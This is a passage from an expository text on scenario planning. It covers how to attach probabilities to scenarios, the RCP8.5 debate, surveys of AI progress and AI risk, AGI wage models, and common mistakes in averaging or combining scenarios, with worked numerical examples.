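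Planners often describe their scenarios as "equally plausible", which sounds like a compromise between giving them equal attention and calling them equally probable. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) reports that a manager at National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity network, said in 2014 that the company attached no probabilities to its energy scenarios and liked to believe that each was "equally plausible". The paper objects that this encourages people to treat no scenario as more likely than another. A scenario is either plausible or not, so the word "equally" adds nothing, and readers who think it must add something will probably take it to mean equal probability.

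National Grid's 2018 set had four scenarios, arranged in a two-by-two grid by how quickly Britain decarbonised and how far energy production moved away from large central plants. Two of them met the government's target of cutting emissions by 80 per cent by 2050 and two did not. Treating the four as equally likely would have implied that Britain had a 50 per cent chance of meeting the target, simply because of how the planners had set up the grid.

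Some guides to scenario planning, including Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View*, advise choosing scenarios of roughly similar probability. Three scenarios at 25, 35 and 40 per cent would be acceptable, but three at 1, 10 and 89 per cent would not. A reader who assumed that the first three were equally likely would be wrong by at most about eight percentage points. But planners have to estimate the probabilities before they can follow this advice, so they cannot just assume that their scenarios are equally likely. The advice also excludes rare disasters, which are often the reason for writing scenarios. A government preparing for a 2 per cent chance of losing control of its power grid would have to include a scenario that it knew was much less likely than the others.

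Millett doubts that leaving out probabilities makes people give the scenarios equal attention. In his experience, teams and executives focus on the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect their company's culture and their own wishes. Assigning probabilities forces them to examine likely scenarios that they dislike. He had worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with a method that uses probabilities, so he knew the problem well but was not neutral about the solution. He advises using probabilities if a team has the time and is comfortable with them. The accountancy partners could do both by spending an afternoon on each scenario before discussing probabilities.

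### How a high-emissions pathway became the expected future

Climate researchers have argued for longer than those in most fields about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a set of emissions scenarios without saying how likely they were. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed probabilities and would make up their own if experts did not provide them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on social choices, and that researchers cannot assign probabilities to these choices as they can to physical quantities.

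The next set, four pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations, also came without probabilities. *The Scenario Culture* suggests two reasons for this. Political and social behaviour is very hard to predict over such long periods, and governments may change course because of what the scenarios show. In the highest pathway, RCP8.5, there are no new policies to reduce emissions, the world relies heavily on fossil fuels, and emissions rise to about three times their current level.

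Many researchers, officials and journalists described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more. In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the pathway was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future and required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by then, well below what the pathway implies.

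Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later that year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of those in RCP8.5. They also found that, of the four pathways, it best matched emissions up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that this match depended heavily on estimates of land-use emissions, and that projected fossil fuel emissions were well below those in the pathway.

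The match with past emissions is weak evidence about the end of the century, because the four pathways had not diverged much by 2020. The projections to 2050 are more relevant, but someone could accept them and still doubt that coal use will grow fivefold by 2100. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since RCP8.5 might be a reasonable guide to the next few decades but a poor one to the end of the century.

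Later assessments have mostly supported Hausfather and Peters on the longer period. In its 2021 report, the IPCC still did not attach probabilities to its scenarios, but noted that the likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 was considered low because of recent developments in the energy sector. The researchers designing scenarios for the next generation of climate models have since judged such high emissions implausible and lowered the top of their range. RCP8.5 can still be useful for studying the effects of extreme warming, especially because the climate could be more sensitive to emissions than expected.

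Users of RCP8.5 treated it as the expected future, largely because of a label, rather than giving the four pathways equal weight as a reader of the British AI scenarios might. Schneider had been right that people would supply their own probabilities, but hardly anyone wrote them down, so nobody could check them.

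## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

Planners have disagreed about putting probabilities on scenarios almost since companies began to write them. According to Millett, Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four futures for the American consumer market in 1980 and estimated how likely each one was. Wack's team at Shell refused to assign probabilities. Wack wanted managers to rely less on financial forecasts, and he thought scenarios with percentages attached would look too much like those forecasts. Wilson later joined SRI, worked closely with the Shell planners and gave up using probabilities.

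### Why some planners refuse

Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, report that Shell also avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s on logical grounds, because they assume a complete list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The three researchers agree with Shell that nobody can write such a list for the distant future, which will include things nobody has yet imagined. For example, if the accountancy partners had divided 100 per cent among their first four stories, they would have given zero probability to the tax authority calculating people's tax itself.

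Derbyshire and colleagues also draw on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years' time. "We simply do not know," he concluded. Keynes was right that no formula gives these probabilities, but people can judge a probability without calculating it. The volunteers in the IARPA tournament did so with some success, but only for events a few months away, so Keynes's argument still has force for events decades away.

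They also argue that a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it, and borrow a tennis example from two philosophers. A woman can bet on three matches. She knows the players in match A well and expects an even contest. She knows nothing about the players in match B. She has heard that match C is between a professional and an amateur, but not which is which. She might give every player a 50 per cent chance, yet many people in her position would bet only on match A.

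The example shows why forecasters should record how much they know as well as how likely they think something is. Learning the professional's name would move the probability for match C to nearly 0 or 100 per cent, so a bettor would do well to find it out first. But forecasters can still give a probability without it. Derbyshire and colleagues mainly want planners to measure evidence at an earlier step, when they choose the two axes of a grid. They recommend choosing the important factors for which planners have the least evidence about whether the outcome will be high or low. A mining company might know that sales of electric cars in five years could be as low as 20 million or as high as 100 million, but have little idea which figure will be closer. It can choose car sales as an axis without giving either figure a probability.

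### Potential surprise

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle developed an alternative to probability called potential surprise, which Derbyshire describes in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. Someone imagines an outcome and asks how surprised they would be if it happened while they still saw the world as they do today. The answer ranges from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible.

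Suppose the accountancy partners ask who will prepare most people's tax returns in 2032, and score each answer from 0 to 10 by how much it would surprise them. Accountants get 0, software companies 2 and the tax authority 5. Somebody then suggests banks, which get 6. The other scores can stay as they are because surprise scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. If the partners had given the first three answers probabilities that added up to 100 per cent, they would have had to take the banks' share from the others.

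Shackle's concept of potential surprise leaves room for outcomes that nobody has listed, and it resembles the way Shell's planners judged scenarios by plausibility. Shackle wrote to Jefferson, by then Shell's chief economist, of an "essential unity" between his own ideas and the company's scenario planning.

Shackle also explained how to choose between actions. For each action, the decision maker picks the possible gain and the possible loss that most hold their attention, given the size of each and how surprising it would be. They then compare the actions on those two outcomes. This method can leave out the probability of a loss, even when the decision depends on it. Suppose the firm could lose £100,000 if its AI system fails, and an insurer offers full cover for £25,000. The average loss is £10,000 if the chance of failure is 10 per cent and £40,000 if it is 40 per cent, so the cover costs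 more than the average loss in the first case and less in the second. A failure might not surprise the partners much in either case, so Shackle's method could miss this difference.

Shackle rejected probability because some decisions change the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody can repeat them and count the results. When a government develops a new weapon, for instance, its enemies respond with weapons of their own. But a forecaster can give a 20 per cent chance to each of a hundred different one-off events and later check whether about 20 of them happened. Surprise scores are much harder to check, because a score of zero is consistent with the outcome either happening or not happening.

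### Why others want the numbers

When scenarios come without probabilities, people still form opinions about how likely they are, as happened with RCP8.5. Millett argues that stating a probability makes people explain their judgement, which exposes hidden assumptions to criticism. Suppose one accountancy partner gives the signature rule an 80 per cent chance of surviving and another gives it 40 per cent. When they explain their figures, they learn that the first is counting on the professional body to protect its members, while the second has heard that ministers want cheaper accountancy. If both had called the rule's survival plausible, they might not have noticed that they disagreed.

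Millett adds that probabilities help a team distinguish the future it expects from the one it wants, and work out what would make the desired future more likely. Battelle, the research institute where he worked, built software for this. Its teams chose up to 24 factors, gave each two to four possible outcomes and estimated each outcome's starting probability. Experts then scored how the outcomes affected one another. The program used these scores to raise or lower the probabilities until each outcome happened or did not, and it ranked the resulting scenarios by how often they came up.

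Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin argued in 2014 that planners do not have to choose between plausibility and probability. The accountancy partners, for example, could use plausibility while they collect stories, because percentages might discourage people from adding more. They could then turn to probabilities when they decide how much to spend, since they can hardly make that decision without implying a probability. If they refuse to pay £5,000 for guaranteed protection against a £100,000 loss, they are acting as if the chance of that loss were below about 5 per cent.

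### Turning a story into something that can have a probability

A detailed story is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, so the partners have to widen each one into a class of futures that would pose much the same problem for the firm. In their original story, the month when AI agents take over the drafting could change without much effect on the partners, but it matters a great deal whether staff still have to correct the agents' work.

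The class also needs clear boundaries. "Agents become reliable" is too vague, because two partners could look at the same records in 2031 and disagree about whether it had happened. "In 2030, agents complete at least nine in ten of the firm's tax returns without correction" is much clearer.

No future may belong to two classes. The easiest way to ensure this is to divide the values of one measure at one date, so that a share of returns below 90% belongs to one class and a share of 90% or more to another. The British AI scenarios would need a similar rule, such as classifying futures by how capable AI is at the end of 2030. A future that began as Slow Burn and ended as Take-Off would then count only as Take-Off.

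Finally, the partners need a residual scenario to cover the futures that fit none of the other classes. Here those are the futures in which the firm prepares no tax returns in 2030. The tax authority might have taken over the work, the firm might have closed, or something nobody has thought of might have happened.

A residual scenario answers Shell's logical objection, because a list that includes "none of these" is complete by definition. But the partners still have to give a probability to futures they cannot describe. People tend to give a vague category a lower probability than they would give its parts combined if those were listed separately, so the residual will often be too small. The firm's own history could help the partners set it. If events nobody had written down upset two of the firm's last five three-year plans, the partners would need a good reason to give the residual only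 1 per cent in the next one.

### Calculating the probability of an event

Once exactly one class must come true, the partners can use the law of total probability to calculate the chance of an event:

P(E) = sum of P(E given S) × P(S).

Here P(S) is the probability of a scenario class, also called its weight, and P(E given S) is the conditional probability of the event if that class comes true. The partners multiply the two for each class and add the results. The table shows this calculation, with invented numbers, for the chance that the firm makes a loss in 2030.

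| What happens in 2030 | Weight | Chance of a loss if it happens | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents complete fewer than nine in ten returns without correction | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Agents complete at least nine in ten without correction | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| The firm prepares no tax returns (the residual) | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **17.5%** |

Equal weights would have given 31.7 per cent, nearly twice as much. The residual has the smallest weight but contributes 7 of the 17.5 percentage points. Its 70 per cent is also the least reliable number in the table, because it applies to futures the partners have mostly not imagined.

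The total probability of a loss would be 10.5 per cent if the firm never made a loss in the residual futures, and 20.5 per cent if it always did. The partners can therefore report that range without guessing what the residual contains, provided they trust the other numbers. The range is always as wide as the residual's weight. If the residual were 60 per cent, the range would span 60 percentage points, and the partners would do better to follow Shell and leave the numbers out.

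### Surveys about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities asked people to weight AI scenarios in this way for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, people who work in AI companies or AI policy, members of the American public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average. Of the 4,866 experts they invited, 147 completed it, and 121 of these, including 69 economists, met the criteria for the final sample.

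The participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, it can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. In the table, the probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians.

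| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Annual growth in 2045–2049, overall | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The survey asked separately about AI progress and its effects, so the researchers could tell which of the two caused more disagreement. Economists disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, rather than of how fast AI would improve. Much of the dispute would therefore remain even if they agreed on how likely each scenario is.

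A conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The median economist expected 59.2 per cent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 55.0 per cent if it is rapid. The researchers estimate that this difference amounts to about 10 million jobs, but warn that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

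The survey had no residual scenario. Participants judged which of the three descriptions a panel of experts would consider the best match in 2030, so a future in which AI stalls completely would count as slow. The economists' 39 per cent is the chance that the slow description fits best, which is higher than the chance that the description comes true.

An earlier survey by the institute had the same feature. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's regular survey of AI experts, in which roughly half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between the experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A critic objects in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the panel's slowest scenario assumes very fast progress. An expert who expected much slower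 progress would still have had to choose that scenario, and readers could take the choice as agreement with its description.

The critic also points out that the panel was asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) stays closer to the question, reporting that the average expert thought 23 per cent of the panelists would choose the rapid scenario and 28 per cent the slow one. These percentages can be very different from probabilities. One expert might be sure that progress will be moderate but that 23 per cent of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77 per cent chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23 per cent, but the first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will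 choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23 per cent chance.

Karger and colleagues checked that each person's probabilities added up to 100 per cent and that their conditional forecasts were consistent with their overall ones. They invited people whose answers failed a check to revise them. Even so, when they fitted curves to the economists' forecasts, between 11 and 21 per cent of the results were incoherent, depending on the question. For example, an economist might give rapid progress a 30 per cent chance and think that growth would then have an even chance of exceeding 5 per cent. The overall chance of such growth must then be at least 0.30 × 0.50, or 15 per cent. If the economist's overall forecast gives it only 5 per cent, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Some of the incoherence in the survey may come from the curves, since the researchers fitted each one to only three points.

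Applying the scenario weights to the published forecasts can also mislead, because most of these forecasts are medians. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 8.0 per cent of work hours in 2030 if progress is slow, 12.9 per cent if it is moderate and 24.2 per cent if it is rapid. Weighting these figures by the economists' average probabilities gives 12.6 per cent, but their median overall forecast was 10.1 per cent. The difference does not show that the economists were inconsistent, because this weighting works for averages but not, in general, for medians.

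Other surveys use test results or dates instead of asking which scenario description fits best. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot in which eight experts and ten superforecasters made forecasts conditional on hypothetical results of AI evaluations. It is usually easier to tell whether a system has reached a given test score than whether progress has been "moderate". The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a survey that asked when the rapid scenario would arrive. A question about dates can include "later or never" as an answer, so people who expect slower progress can assign probability to it.

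### A survey of 24 AI risks

In some surveys, respondents estimate how likely outcomes are under each scenario but not how likely the scenarios are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk over the five years to September 2030. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

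For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

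| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent.

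The researchers did not ask the experts how likely each scenario was, so these figures do not give the experts' overall probability of catastrophic harm. A reader who gave business as usual 60 per cent and mitigations 40 per cent would get 0.60 × 21.5 + 0.40 × 12, or 17.7 per cent, for dangerous capabilities. But this calculation assumes that the two scenarios cover every future, and governments might instead ban the most powerful systems or repeal existing rules. The scenarios also lack clear boundaries. The researchers deliberately kept the description of mitigations short and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies.

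The probabilities may be too high. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, the participants were specialists in AI risk without a proven forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. The response format may also have raised the estimates. Someone who divides 100 points equally among five levels of harm gives 20 per cent to catastrophe, and people's answers tend to drift towards an equal split, a bias known as partition dependence. The study did not test for this bias. The definition of catastrophe matters too, because a loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that used a far stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

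The 24 risks cannot serve as scenario classes either, because they overlap. If AI helped somebody make a biological weapon, the resulting deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the probabilities into one figure. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If the same few events accounted for all 18 risks, the chance could be as low as 10 per cent.

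## What goes wrong when scenarios are combined

Planners with several scenarios, and perhaps a probability for each, often want to combine them into one number or one story. If exactly one scenario must come true, they can calculate the overall probability of an event by multiplying its chance in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adding the results. Other ways of combining scenarios look similar but can give badly wrong answers.

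### Averaging outcomes

Suppose a finance ministry has three scenarios for economic growth over the next ten years. It gives a 50 per cent chance to growth of 1 per cent a year, 40 per cent to growth of 3 per cent and 10 per cent to growth of 20 per cent, driven by AI. The average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.7 per cent.

The average growth rate is 3.7 per cent, but no scenario has that rate, and there is a 90 per cent chance that growth will be 3 per cent or less. The least likely scenario contributes 2 of the 3.7 percentage points. Moving five percentage points of probability from the slowest scenario to the fastest would raise the average to 4.65 per cent.

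The ministry might then compound 3.7 per cent over ten years and conclude that the economy will be 1.44 times its present size. Averaging the economy's final size across the three scenarios gives a different answer.

| Annual growth | Weight | Size after ten years (today = 1) | Weight × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 3% | 40% | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 10% | 6.19 | 0.62 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **1.71** |

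Reaching 1.71 would take steady growth of about 5.5 per cent a year. The average of 3.7 per cent is correct for the first year, but after that the fast scenario pulls further ahead of the others each year.

If taxes always raise the same share of national income, the figure of 1.71 gives the right average for tax revenue in ten years. But suppose the ministry promises pensions that the country can afford only if the economy grows to at least 1.5 times its present size. An average of 1.71 makes the promise look safe, yet there is a 90 per cent chance that the economy will be too small. The ministry can avoid this mistake by keeping all three outcomes and their weights, working out the effect on pensions in each, and summarising only at the end.

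*The Scenario Culture* raises a similar objection to Bayesian model averaging, a statistical method that weights the results of several models by their probabilities. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, at most one will happen, and it will not be an average of them all. This is a good reason not to treat the average as a description of the future, though the average can still be the right number to use for a bet.

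Combining people's forecasts can hide disagreement in the same way. Suppose one economist is sure that growth will be between 0 and 2 per cent, and another is sure it will be between 8 and 10 per cent. Averaging the two low figures and the two high figures gives a range of 4 to 6 per cent, which both economists rule out. Pooling their forecasts keeps both ranges and gives each a 50 per cent chance.

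Karger and colleagues summarised their survey using both medians and pooled forecasts. The median economist expected 55 per cent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The pooled forecasts gave about a one-in-seven chance that the share would be below 45 per cent. The researchers used medians for their main results because individual answers are noisy, and they cite evidence that this approach may be more accurate. The median may well be better for a single best guess, but anyone planning for a mass departure from work needs to see the pooled forecasts too.

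### Averages in economic models of AI

Economic models of AI show how much an average of scenarios can leave out. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine would need to do them. Machines take over the easiest tasks first. This can raise wages at first, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain. But if automation runs far ahead of investment, there are too many workers for those tasks, and people have to compete directly with machines. Wages then fall to what a machine would earn. More investment can make labour scarce again, as long as some tasks still need people.

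| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

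An average of these four wage paths would match none of them. The average of the two AGI dates, 12.5 years, also matches neither scenario. By then, machines have been able to do everything for more than seven years in one scenario and still cannot in the other.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the American economy in 2030. The table applies the ministry's weights to their results as an illustration. GDP and wages are measured relative to what they would have been without AI.

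| Result in 2030 | Modest (50%) | Substantial (40%) | Extreme (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +7.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | −1.1% |
| Wages in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 5.0% |

The average for GDP is reasonable for estimating average tax revenue. The average for unemployment could help estimate the average cost of benefits, but not how large a reserve to keep. A fund that can cover 6 per cent unemployment looks adequate if the average is 5 per cent, but it would run out in the extreme scenario. An office worker who sees only an expected wage loss of 1.1 per cent can't tell that their career might barely change in one scenario and may need replacing in another.

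Even within one scenario, an average can hide large losses. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, but people in cognitive occupations earn 31 per cent less in total, and everyone else earns more by nearly the same amount.

Korinek and colleagues avoided averaging too early when they surveyed American adults about AI. They ran each person's answers through their model separately, for 3,259 people, and then summarised the results. The median effect was an 8.6 per cent increase in GDP, and the middle half of the results ranged from about 3 to 19 per cent.

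Averaging forecasts also makes sense only if they measure the same thing. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 per cent to annual growth over a decade. The forecast by the research group Epoch AI is for world output, while the one by the consultancy McKinsey is for productivity in 47 countries.

### Adding and multiplying probabilities

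*The Scenario Culture* gives the example of a local council considering a district heating scheme, which would pipe heat to many buildings. An environmentally minded party may win the next election, and there are rumours that it would raise both carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. Suppose the council has one scenario in which the taxes rise and another in which the subsidies rise. It gives each a 30 per cent chance, and both together a 20 per cent chance.

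| | Subsidies rise | Subsidies do not rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon taxes rise | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Carbon taxes do not rise | 10% | 60% | 70% |
| **Total** | **30%** | **70%** | **100%** |

The chance that at least one of them rises is 40 per cent. Someone who simply adds the two probabilities gets 60 per cent, because this counts the futures with both increases twice. The correct sum subtracts the overlap once:

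30 + 30 − 20 = 40 per cent.

The probabilities can be added only when the scenarios cannot both happen. If the council knew the two probabilities but not the chance of both increases, it could say only that the chance of at least one increase was between 30 and 60 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of a tax increase and a subsidy increase gives a 9 per cent chance of both, which would be right only if the two were independent. In the table, the scenarios where taxes rise have a total probability of 30 per cent, and those where subsidies also rise account for 20 of those 30 percentage points. The probability that subsidies rise if taxes do is therefore 67 per cent, and 0.30 × 0.67 gives the correct figure of 20 per cent.

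The election explains most of this connection. Suppose the party has a 25 per cent chance of winning. If it wins, each increase has a 90 per cent chance, and if it loses, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each increase then has an overall chance of 30 per cent, as before. If the election is the only thing that connects them, the council can multiply separately for each election result and combine the answers:

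0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.21.

That is close to the council's estimate of 20 per cent. A connection can also make two scenarios less likely to happen together. If a government saw carbon taxes as a replacement for subsidies, the chance that both would rise might be well below 9 per cent.

### Mixing features from different scenarios

Someone looking for a worst case might take the fastest AI progress from one scenario and the weakest institutions from another. The result can be plausible, since weak regulation might let developers move faster. But features that make sense in their original scenarios can conflict when combined.

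Suppose that in the first story AI triples the speed of AI research by 2028, and one company is a year ahead of its rivals. In the second, diplomacy fails to prevent a blockade of Taiwan, and AI companies cannot protect their models from theft. The Centre for Future Generations notes that losing Taiwan's chips would hold back AI development, and that theft could let a rival country catch up quickly. Checking the features in pairs therefore shows that the blockade may conflict with the faster research, and the weak security with the company's lead.

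| From the fast story | From the weak-institutions story | Problem | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI triples the speed of AI research by 2028 | A blockade cuts off Taiwan's chips | Developers run short of chips for training and research | The blockade begins after developers have stocked up |
| One company is a year ahead | Thieves can steal its best models | Its rivals can soon catch up | The thieves get only old models |

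Each solution makes the combined story more coherent but also less likely, because it adds an assumption. The writer also has to work out what follows from each assumption. If the blockade begins only after developers have stocked up on chips, for instance, progress may slow a year or two later as those chips become outdated.

The Government Office for Science says that the future will include elements of each of its five AI scenarios. The foreword to the same report says only that it "may", which is easier to defend. AI progress cannot have both slowed and taken off by 2030, so any mixture would have to take different features from different scenarios or follow them at different times.

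A combination of scenarios is sound if its author has worked out what causes each feature and checked that those causes can coexist. Suppose a labour ministry wants to combine the many new jobs of Augmented Growth with the weak international cooperation of Transformation Economy. The jobs may disappear along with the cooperation if firms in Augmented Growth keep people involved because international standards require it, but they could survive if firms keep people involved because domestic insurers insist on human checks.

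The ministry should then treat the mixture as a new scenario, with its own story and its own probability. If the two original scenarios had probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent, it would be wrong to average them and give the mixture 25 per cent. The mixture's probability could be close to zero, or higher than either, depending on how broadly the ministry defines each scenario. If exactly one scenario in the set must come true, the ministry would also have to subtract the mixture's probability from the scenarios that previously covered those futures.

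Korinek and colleagues reran their model with a mixture of scenarios. They kept the capability, adoption and productivity gains of the substantial scenario but took three assumptions from the extreme one: AI use mostly replaces workers, displaced workers struggle to change occupation, and no new tasks appear for people. They also made it harder for the economy to add capital, such as machines and data centres. GDP in 2030 was 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, but total labour income was lower by 4.3 per cent of no-AI GDP. Labour income is slightly higher than without AI in all three original scenarios, so no weighted average of them could have produced this result.

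Copying results from one scenario to another would not have worked either. Applying the extreme scenario's labour share of 45.2 per cent to the substantial scenario's GDP gives a loss of labour income equal to about 11 per cent of no-AI GDP, more than twice the loss in the model. Labour's share falls so far in the extreme scenario partly because AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, which it does not do in the mixture.

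In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) also deliberately combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a higher share of income for owners of capital in different ways in their scenarios for American government debt. The combinations matter because a government that taxes wages more heavily than profits may gain less revenue from growth if most of the new income goes to owners of capital.

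### Counting agreement as evidence

Scenarios that reach the same conclusion are separate evidence for it only if they rest on independent sources. Suppose three of the accountancy partners each write a scenario, and the signature rule survives in all three. Each partner began by thinking the rule had an even chance of surviving, then asked somebody at the professional body, who said it would survive. Suppose such a person is twice as likely to say this when the rule will survive as when it won't. Three independent contacts would raise the odds to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89 per cent. But if all three partners spoke to the same person, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

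Scenario writers can also build a conclusion into every scenario. One of the Government Office for Science's key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. This holds in all five of its scenarios because even the lowest point on its capability scale assumes AI systems more capable than those of 2026. The finding is probably right, but its support comes from the research behind the scenarios, not from the number of scenarios in which it holds.

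*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) has a clearer case of borrowing. It compares five growth scenarios based on different people's views. One is based on Yudkowsky's expectation that growth will stay at 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, but the paper's version assumes that world GDP follows the baseline AGI scenario until 2030. The two scenarios agree about growth up to 2030 because one copies the other.

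In economic models, shared equations can have the same effect. Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios reach full automation 15 years apart, but long-run growth in both is

(*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η* = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18, or 18 per cent a year.

Here *A* is the output from each unit of capital, *ρ* is how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, *δ* is how fast capital wears out, and *η* is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. The date of full automation does not appear in the formula, so we learn nothing new about growth from the two scenarios agreeing. Raising *η* from 2 to 3 would lower the figure to 12 per cent in both.

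Korinek and Suh also leave resources in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, out of all four of their main scenarios. When they add such a resource to the business-as-usual scenario and give it a 10 per cent share of income, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising for ever.

A single number shared by all the scenarios can be just as important. In all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, average wages are higher than they would have been without AI, but this assumes that a 1 per cent rise in what capital earns increases the supply of capital by about 3 per cent. When the researchers reduced this response to 1 per cent, average wages fell below their no-AI level in both scenarios they tested, by 1.6 per cent in the substantial scenario and 9.2 per cent in the extreme one.

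The same researchers report that simulations based on their survey of American adults produced results close to the substantial scenario, with GDP gains of 8.6 and 8.3 per cent. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do more of people's work by 2030 than the scenario assumes, but expected it to be used less to replace workers. The simulations also took several assumptions from the scenario, including how easily the economy adds capital. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that the scenario is right.

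Published estimates can share a source without readers noticing. Korinek and colleagues say that the substantial scenario is comparable to several earlier forecasts, including one by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Karger and colleagues note that this forecast relies on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks AI could do. Korinek and colleagues used ratings from the same study to choose how many tasks AI would affect by 2030. If the ratings are too high, both estimates may be too high.

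Agreement between scenarios is more informative when researchers change an assumption and still reach the same conclusion. Korinek and Suh prove that once machines do every task, wages fall to the level of machines' earnings, however much people save. But this result depends on machines actually taking over every job. If society reserved enough work for people, such as serving as judges or clergy, wages could keep growing even after full automation became possible.

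*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares models that make different assumptions. It finds that fully automating production would robustly raise growth and reduce labour's share of income. Whether wages rise or fall depends on a model's assumptions, such as how important natural resources are and which kinds of technology improve.

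## Comparing actions across scenarios

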